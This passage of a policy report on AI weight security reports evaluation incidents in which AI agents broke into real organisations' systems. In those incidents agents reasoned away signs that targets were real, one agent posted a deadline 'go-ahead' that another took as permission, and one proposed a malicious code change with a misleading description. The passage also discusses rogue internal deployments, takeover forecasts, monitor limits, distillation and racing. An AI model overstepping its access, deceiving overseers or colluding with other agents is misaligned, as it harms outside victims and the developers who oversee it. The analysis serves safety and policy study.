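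OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open, so the models didn't have to break out of it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

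The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it had too, but reasoned its way out of the suspicion. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it put more of the blame on alignment, citing the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for a narrow task. By then AISI had also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

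Neither company has reported that any model weights left its systems. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its three incidents, and those tests ran on machines with no access to the company's sensitive systems. OpenAI describes its agents taking credentials, test data and code. But they also gained administrator access to one of its internal research clusters, and OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators excluded the extent of the security compromise. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own investigation to judge how close the agents came to any weights. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings of that investigation.

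These incidents are much stronger evidence that models can get past barriers than that escaping is one of their goals. A model trying to raise its test score has no reason to copy itself unless a copy would help it do so. That is only partly reassuring, because people will give agents long and difficult jobs on which extra copies would help. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, which makes it harder to judge how far the instructions encouraged this behavior.

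The SL5 design would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the network it describes has no outside connections. OpenAI's test environment had an indirect one, through a service that supplied software. But the agents could still have attacked other computers on the same network, as they did at OpenAI.

### Harm from inside the perimeter

Even perfect isolation only stops a model from leaving. A model that the developer uses for important work can still do a lot of damage from inside. A model that helps to evaluate its successor could overstate how safe the successor is, and one that designs experiments could steer researchers away from finding its own faults. Neither requires unusual network traffic.

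A group of agents could also run inside the company without its knowledge. METR calls this a "rogue deployment" and examined the risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Such agents would have an advantage over an escaped copy because the developer would be paying for their chips.

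Cotra (2026), who took part in the investigation of the OpenAI incident but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this could lead to disaster. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra argues that hidden agents could interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control how it develops later models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models too. Cotra wrote in late August that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, covert deployment within six months. Cotra also described the incident as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known half a year earlier.

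That comparison is hard to test, and several steps in the argument are speculative. The July agents put little effort into hiding from people. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer, and that some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests when run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. But OpenAI wasn't using those in July, and a company's research models may often run without them. Cotra's forecast also requires another large jump in how ambitious and deceptive agents are, which better training might prevent.

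Security is a particularly sensitive kind of work to give an untrusted model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. They would then be writing and checking the code that is supposed to contain them. RAND's framework asks for eight independent layers of defence at SL5, but layers written by the same model may not be independent. If each of n layers fails with probability q, and there is a probability c that one shared weakness defeats them all, then:

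chance that every layer fails = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of failing. If the layers share no weakness, all four layers of a four-layer system fail together 0.8% of the time, and all eight layers of an eight-layer system less than 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared weakness that defeats every layer, those figures rise to 5.8% and 5.0%, so doubling the number of layers barely reduces the risk. These numbers are illustrative. Keeping models out of security work also has a drawback, because they are good at finding flaws that people miss. Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments since it developed Mythos Preview.

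A model might also take its weights by persuading the people who guard them. Two-person approval depends on two people judging a request separately. If both rely on the same model to explain what a change does, they may both approve something harmful. Greenblatt's example of the most severe attempts at deception is an agent that proposed a malicious code change with a misleading description.

Replacing the two people with two AI agents would be worse. In the OpenAI incident, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission to continue.

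### How the companies responded

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company also tightened access to model weights, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

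OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitoring also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which is harder to monitor in the newer GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly stopped its own tests, until it had put new protections in place. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

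Both companies traced part of the problem to training that had accidentally rewarded cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed sets of training tasks that it had found in its own work. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This fits the intermediate view of alignment, that developers can find and fix such faults if they take enough care. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month from April and found problems in more than 10% of them, but some flawed tasks still got through.

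Anthropic's largest security effort also began in April, before the company knew of any of these incidents and months before it delayed its next model's pretraining. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. They reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk alongside weight theft, and these measures help against both.

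They did nothing to prevent the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, which happened in a partner's test environment. The company says that its April effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. A model can attack other systems from a test machine while its weights stay on the developer's servers, because it can send instructions over the connection that the test requires. A developer that protects only the machines holding the weights leaves this route open.

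## Other routes to the same capability: distillation, stolen ideas and rediscovery

A developer can protect its weights and still lose its advantage if rivals get an equally capable model some other way. They can train their own model on answers bought from the developer's model, steal the developer's methods, or rediscover them independently. The fourth premise of the argument for weight security is that these routes are slow enough for theft to matter. In the formula for the value of protection, r is the share of a theft's harm that would not happen without the theft. If a rival could have the same capability next week anyway, r is close to zero.

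### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer writes many questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student until it gives similar answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team that is short of chips pays for each hard answer once and can reuse it as often as it likes.

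Distillation is a routine technique. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distill commercial models for research.

Distillation works best for skills that examples can demonstrate, such as writing code or planning a task. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, AsiaOne reports, and the student's developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much will depend on other people's breakthroughs. A student may also seem closer to its teacher in ability than it is. Open models, many of them Chinese, trail leading models by more on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones. One possible explanation is that students mostly learn what well-known tests measure.

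Weight security does nothing to stop distillation, because the developer of the student model needs only the answers any customer can get. In February 2026 Anthropic linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. If each answer was about 750 words long, the answers would total roughly 15 gigabytes of text. That is less than 1% of the size of a 2-terabyte model, and about as much as OpenAI is thought to send its customers in 20 minutes. A cap on outgoing data low enough to prevent this would also prevent a company from serving the public. Inference verification, which checks for answers the model would not normally give, would not catch it either, because the answers are genuine.

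### The American accusation and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they say the companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

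In all the methods the agencies describe, the companies gained access to the models as customers. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers and a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. In some requests, they asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that the developer keeps hidden (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying other people's saved conversations with a model is even harder to stop.

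Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry has said that similar charges lack a factual basis and apply a double standard, because many American companies distill Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, confirms that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies published those models for others to use, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competitors.

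Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' token counts measure how much the companies took, not how much it helped. Finding out would require training the same model again without the distilled data. Some details of the accusation are also doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until that September.

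Even if the US government is right, a developer can't distill a model until it has access to that model. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. Outsiders can't collect answers from a model that its developer uses only internally, so they would have to steal its weights or methods, or catch up by themselves. Distillation therefore weakens the case for guarding the weights of models on public sale much more than the case for guarding unreleased ones.

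### Stealing the methods

RAND's 2024 report on model weights did not cover a developer's algorithmic insights, meaning its methods and know-how. A second RAND team, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covered them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026). The team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to obtain a developer's insights. It took 38 from the earlier work on weights and added six, most of which exploit the fact that people can see, hear and repeat an idea. For example, a spy can read a researcher's screen from behind or draw out a secret in friendly conversation, and former employees take what they know to their next job.

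Unlike a weight file, an insight may exist at once in code, a planning document, a slide for executives and the heads of everyone who worked on it. It can also be simple enough to give away in an overheard phone call, as is the case with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Caps on outgoing data slow the theft of a 2-terabyte weight file, but they can't stop a leak that small. The experts saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

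Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five grades of attacker as the security levels for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private copies of AI systems for internal tests, monitoring of important devices |
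| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates, disloyal staff | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Networks without outside connections, soundproofed rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
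| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, nobody in more than one of the top compartments, possibly housing on site |

Each level requires the matching level of weight security, partly because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A company can still choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights, and many probably will, because the upper levels would make ordinary research very hard. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which ISL5 would largely forbid.

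These levels are a first attempt based on little evidence. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, so the panel knew more about how spies work than about which methods are worth stealing. The experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered physical measures such as soundproofing essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

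### How much the methods are worth

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen method is useful only once someone trains a model with it. The method can then improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would need eight times as much computing power to get the same result.

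In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He thinks it has mattered even more than outsiders assumed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. About 32,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and that many chips are within reach of far more organisations than are now at the frontier.

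backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post from the next day, drew a worrying conclusion for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If good methods make modest clusters sufficient, a country could train a dangerous model on chips nobody is watching, and secure weights wouldn't prevent it. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest ones probably used more.

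The final training run accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. A thief with a complete recipe could skip many of the experiments that the rest paid for. Stealing the weights would save the final run too, but if most of the other nine-tenths went to finding out what works, the recipe accounts for more of the savings. Developers act as if they believe this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

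A stolen idea may be worth less than these figures imply, because part of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The test was small, and secret recipes may have improved faster than public ones. But if data matters this much, caps on outgoing data would protect part of the advantage, because a carefully cleaned dataset is a large file.

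Many methods also help more as the training run gets larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A thief with few chips would gain little from such a method. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

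### Finding the methods again

Rivals may discover a method without stealing anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on what outsiders can see. A trick that improves training may leave no trace in the finished model, but everyone could see that OpenAI's first reasoning models worked through problems before answering, and other developers set out to copy them. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, but the American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train it, so R1 isn't clear evidence of independent rediscovery.

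Anthropic may be an example of slower rediscovery. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of notes begun in 2024, a pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's models made the same shift only in late 2025. If the same kind of training caused both shifts, one of the best-funded companies in the field needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method that was publicly known to exist. But many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI tools that help its own researchers. If they are right, it isn't evidence about rediscovery.

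Rediscovery requires computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

A rival with as many good researchers as the leader but a quarter of the computing power would progress at 0.25^0.45, or about 54%, of the leader's speed, so it would need 22 months to find what the leader found in 12. If the rival knew which approach worked, it could skip the dead ends and take less time. Hiring one of the leader's researchers would shorten the time further.

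### The lesson of Unix

Muffett thinks the spread of AI capability makes guarding weights pointless. Muffett's main comparison is with Unix, the operating system that American universities ran in the 1970s and 1980s. Its owner, AT&T, gave universities the source code under strict legal conditions. Muffett, who started working with computers in 1985, remembers people ignoring the conditions and passing copies around. By about 1995 the free system Linux had become a credible replacement, and the secret code had lost most of its value. Attempts to control cryptography and copied music failed in much the same way. In AI, Muffett notes, hobbyists were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers less than two years after the first big leak of a private model.

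The comparison is good evidence that cheap substitutes eventually appear, and open-weight models have confirmed this. But it fits ideas better than it fits weights. AT&T had to give universities the source code so they could do research on it, and a record company has to send its customers the music, but an AI company can sell answers for years without giving any customer the weights. Cryptography is mathematics, which anyone can rediscover or print in a book, so it is more like an algorithmic insight than a multi-terabyte file of weights.

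Volunteers could write Linux on home computers, but nobody can train a frontier model that way. The free substitutes therefore come from a small number of companies that can afford the chips and choose to publish the trained models. Those companies could decide to stop, or governments could make them.

Muffett's own dates weaken the claim that protection is useless, since about 20 years passed between the first restrictions on Unix and a good free replacement. Much shorter delays can matter for AI. Muffett mostly gives advice on winning a market, where a company that keeps secrets will lose to one that shares and moves fast. A few months of secrecy may not help a company much in that contest, but it could give hospitals time to fix their software before criminals have a model like Mythos Preview.

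### How much time secure weights buy

The earlier calculation for open models also works for the other routes. The share r is the number of months before the thief could have had an equal model anyway, divided by 12 and capped at 1. If alignment is easy, protection breaks even at a delay of four and a half months. The delays here are invented.

| Situation | Fastest other route | Delay | r |
|---|---|---|---|
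| An equal model is free to download | Downloading it | None | 0 |
| The model is on sale, and the thief wants only a few of its skills | Distillation | 3 months | 0.25 |
| The model is unreleased, but the thief has its recipe and enough chips | Training from stolen methods | 8 months | 0.67 |
| The model is unreleased, its methods are still secret, and rivals are short of chips | Rediscovery | 18 months | 1 |

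In the first row, securing the weights gains no time. In the second and third rows it gains months, but in the second these are too few to justify the cost. It gains more than a year only in the last row, where the delay depends on methods being secret and chips being scarce. Weight security alone is therefore unlikely to keep a capability scarce for years.

How well distillation substitutes for stealing the weights also depends on what the thief wants. A criminal who needs working attack code may get most of it from a distilled model, but a state that wants AI to do AI research needs a model that can handle long, unfamiliar problems, which are much harder to cover with sample answers.

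A rival will use whichever route is fastest, so closing one of them may achieve nothing. Suppose distillation would take a rival 5 months, stolen methods 8 and rediscovery 14. The rival gets an equal model after 5 months, r is 0.42, and in the easy case weight security is worth about 0.3 units after its costs. Protecting the methods as well changes nothing, because distillation is still the fastest route. If the developer stops distillation, for instance by not selling the model, the delay rises to 8 months and the value of weight security rises to 2.3 units. If it also keeps its methods secret, the delay is 14 months and the value is 5 units. These figures leave out the cost of the other protections, but weight security is worth more after each of these two steps.

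The calculation assumes that each route takes a known amount of time, but any of them might succeed early. If three independent routes each take a year on average and are equally likely to succeed in any month, the first success comes after about four months on average. A developer that assesses each route separately and finds it slow will overestimate how much time it has.

### Stolen weights speed up the other routes

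The other routes weaken the case for securing weights, but stolen weights also make those routes easier. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them to distill the model, learn the developer's methods and do research faster.

Distilling a stolen model is much easier than distilling one through a customer account. Nobody limits the thief's queries or cuts off access, and the thief can read reasoning that is hidden from customers without needing special prompts to extract it. The thief can also record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, whereas a customer usually sees only the chosen token, so the model being trained can learn much more from each answer. The distilled model could be smaller and run on fewer chips, which would help a thief who is short of them.

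The weights also reveal part of how the model was made, including its architecture, though some training methods leave no readable trace in them. A thief who has the weights can run experiments on the model that its developer wouldn't let a customer run.

If the stolen model is good at AI research, the thief can use it to help develop the next one. Suppose the thief would have had an equally capable model after 5 months anyway, and the stolen copy speeds up its research by 50% until then. After 5 months, the thief will have done 7.5 months of work, putting it 2.5 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. The calculation of r leaves out any harm after those 5 months, so it undervalues protecting models that can help build their successors.

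## Whether better security makes racing more attractive

Winning the race to build powerful AI is worth less if rivals can steal the winner's model. Better security makes winning more valuable, so it may give companies and governments a stronger reason to race. Developers that race spend less time on safety, so better security could cause some of the harm it is supposed to prevent.

Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, object that better security could make racing more attractive. One imagines two rival states. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, both will soon have advanced AI. Secure weights make winning better and losing worse, so both states have more reason to try to win. The post presents this as a plausible side-effect and doesn't argue that security is harmful on balance.

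In the other post, Jordan compares two extreme worlds. In an insecure world where anyone can steal any model, training one brings no profit or military advantage. Only a rich philanthropist who wanted everyone to have artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would pay to build it. In a completely secure world, whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race is huge. The real world lies between the two, and Jordan thinks each step towards the secure one makes racing more appealing.

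*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue for restraint. It lists theft and cyberattacks among the reasons a racing country may never get far ahead, and accepts that better cybersecurity could remove them.

### The size of the prize

Suppose that being the only holder of a very capable model is worth 100 units, that sharing it with a thief is worth 40, and that racing costs 50. These numbers and the others in this section are illustrative. If t is the chance of theft, then:

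expected prize = 100 × (1 − t) + 40 × t

Cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 10% raises the expected prize from 46 to 94, which is enough to make racing worthwhile.

The developer would race only if the probability of theft were below about 83%. In the earlier example, protection lowered that probability from 60% to 20%, which would raise the prize from 64 to 88. The developer would race in both cases, though it might spend more to win the larger prize.

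This calculation leaves out the rival. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a game in which two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. A cautious country still has a chance x of beating one that races. If either country races, both bear a shared cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. Racing against a cautious rival pays if:

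(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If this holds, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If it doesn't hold, two cautious countries have no reason to change course. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so both need some trust in each other to stay cautious.

Theft reduces the difference between A and B. With the numbers above, the winner expects 100 − 60t and the loser expects 40t, so the difference is 100 × (1 − t). If x is 0.2, the results are:

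| Chance of theft | Difference between winning and losing | Racing pays if the shared cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 3 |
| 60% | 40 | 12 |
| 20% | 80 | 24 |
| 10% | 90 | 27 |

If the shared cost is 15, lowering the chance of theft from 60% to 20% turns a stable situation into a race. This supports the objection, because the protection changes the decision in this case.

One country's security also affects how much the other gains by winning. Suppose both start with a 90% chance of theft and the United States lowers its own to 10%. The difference between winning and losing rises from 10 to 58 for the United States and from 10 to 42 for China. China's figure rises even though its own security hasn't changed, because if it loses, it is now much less likely to succeed in stealing the American model.

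Better security adds less to the appeal of racing when rivals can reach the same capability in other ways. If a rival has a 50% chance of catching up without stealing the weights, cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 10% raises the expected prize in the first example by 24 units instead of 48. Anyone who thinks that distillation or stolen methods make weight security pointless therefore has less reason to worry that it will encourage racing.

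### Whether developers take theft into account

Jordan noticed that the objection implies hardly anyone should pay to develop the leading companies' models, since states can probably steal them already. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI.

One explanation is that companies give theft little thought. Brundage points out that people are bad at planning for the long term, and that a company may face no consequences for a hack the public never hears about. If a developer ignores theft when deciding how fast to build AI, making theft less likely won't lead it to speed up.

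A developer may also keep its commercial profits after a theft. A foreign government that uses a stolen model for spying doesn't take the developer's customers, and few large businesses would risk buying access to a stolen copy. If the model is worth 100 to the company when it isn't stolen and 80 when shared with a thief, the expected prize is 82 even with a 90% chance of theft, well above the cost of racing. The leading companies already spend heavily even though they are only months apart and will probably have to share the prize.

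The objection that better security makes racing more attractive is weak for companies as they behave now. It applies better to governments, which care less about sales than about being stronger than their rivals. If governments take over more of the decisions about frontier AI, the risk of theft could start to affect the pace of development.

### What a rival does if it can steal

Weak security can slow the race only if a rival that can steal models also puts less effort into developing its own. Karl Mueller describes how this might happen in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and believing it could put the technology to better use. Espionage would then be a priority, and attacking American AI projects would be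 counterproductive. Strong weight security would make this strategy much harder, so China might race instead.

A rival can steal weights and still race. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses as an example, the theft of Agent-2 starts a sprint to copy the system and run it at scale. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in games about AI competition, and that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. Fiction and games are weak evidence, but these examples don't support the idea that theft alone calms a race.

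Theft also shortens the lead that a careful developer can use for safety work. The worst timing may be weak security followed by strong security. If a rival steals a model that speeds up AI research and the developer then secures everything it builds afterwards, the developer has reason to hurry both because a competitor is close and because it expects to keep its advantage if it wins.

Fear can drive states to race even when they have little to gain from winning. A government that doesn't know how far its rival has got may assume the worst, and spies who can reach the rival's models help correct such mistakes. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states can't judge each other's progress. Tight security could prolong that uncertainty. It could also make agreements to slow down more tempting to break. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*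 (2026) finds that a company has more to gain from breaking such an agreement if its rival takes longer to notice what it has built. But a country can protect its weights and still reveal what its models can do.

Leaders might also overestimate what they would gain by winning the race. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that even a large lead in AI wouldn't let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, or give it much power to coerce one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drive an all-out race. Persuading governments that the advantage is smaller would reduce the incentive to race without leaving any weights exposed. That could be difficult, because AI companies attract investors by promising the opposite.

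### A lead that nobody can take away

Theft can limit the power of whoever wins the race. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would dominate the world, partly because China could steal the model and keep up even if its own AI industry couldn't. Perfect security would remove this limit. A company or government that alone held a vastly superior model might then be too powerful for anyone to resist. This danger is greatest if alignment is easy, because the model would do whatever its holder asked.

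Stealing model weights is a poor way to limit the power of whoever controls the model. Theft helps the states with the best intelligence services, some of them authoritarian, and does nothing for courts, parliaments or small countries. If China stole a copy of an American model, that wouldn't protect Americans from an American company or government that abused the original.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions how much power a lead in AI confers. Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers, and that the country with the best model may not lead in any of these. If Bauschard is right, theft by an authoritarian state is less dangerous than Amodei fears, and a secure American lead is less dangerous too. If Amodei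 is right about the military value of a lead, leaving the weights exposed is a reckless way to restrain an American company. Laws on how the company may use its models, and outsiders with the authority to check compliance, would restrain it more directly.

### Sabotage in place of theft

A state that can't steal its rival's model might try to wreck the project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default. States could start by hacking projects and corrupting models, then escalate to destroying data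 centres or chip supply chains.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. But they think security that could stop a superpower is implausible, and that trying to build it would probably raise the risk of escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences on similar grounds in 1972, because such defences might have weakened nuclear deterrence.

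A reader's comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article treats stealing weights as a mild form of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything. If security rules out theft, the remaining options are more violent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Bauschard similarly warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince China that it has little time left to act.

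Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would deter countries as nuclear threats do. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually and no obvious step justifies a strike. The attacker also can't be sure of success, since its target can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Sabotage could also lead to a much larger war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

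Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would be a clear enough reason to act. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene, and note that data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide or defend. *Refining MAIM* points out that this depends on outsiders being able to detect dangerous progress and stop it before it goes too far.

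Even if MAIM works, it is unclear whether weight security would undermine it. Security would block some quiet sabotage along with theft, because corrupting a model's weights requires much the same access as copying them. But it wouldn't protect a power station from a missile. A rival would keep its most destructive options, but these are also the most dangerous for it to use, so many governments would probably give up rather than escalate.

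Even a small chance of escalation could cancel the benefit of preventing theft. If one prevented theft in ten led to an attack, and each attack did ten times as much harm as a theft, the whole benefit would be lost. A war between nuclear powers would do far more harm than that, so a much smaller chance of war could be enough. Mueller points out that most defensive measures give a country little power to attack, and so shouldn't alarm a rival much. The way a country introduces them may still matter, because a sudden lockdown just before a breakthrough would probably look more threatening than protections built up over several years.

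### Where the objection is strongest

If alignment is easy, racing does less damage, and Jordan accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about misuse. Protection against criminals (SL3) hardly affects the race between states, so the racing objection applies mainly to SL4 and SL5.

If alignment is moderately hard, better security encourages racing, but it also gives a careful developer more time to find and fix faults. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leading developer uses the extra time for safety work.

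The objection is strongest if alignment is hard and governments don't realise it. They would then decide whether to race using too low an estimate of the shared cost, but the damage would depend on the true cost. A government that estimates the cost at 15 would start racing when security improved, even if the true cost were several times higher. In the earlier table on the value of protection, the level below which side-harms would have left protection worthwhile in the hard case would have been 7.6 instead of 8.

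Governments that understood the danger would behave differently. In the two-country game, a believed cost above 30 keeps caution stable even if nobody can steal anything. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result with another model of the American-Chinese race. In the simplest version of that model, both countries end up sabotaging each other, but adding shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

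### Agreements, inspection and shared benefits

To cooperate, each country would still need a way to check that the other isn't racing. Abraham and colleagues conclude that verification makes mutual caution easier to sustain, because each country would race if it expected its rival to. Inspectors, or evaluators working inside the companies, could supply the information that spies now provide. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, warn that inspections could expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses, so governments may refuse them. Securing the weights would make inspections less risky but wouldn't protect the algorithms.

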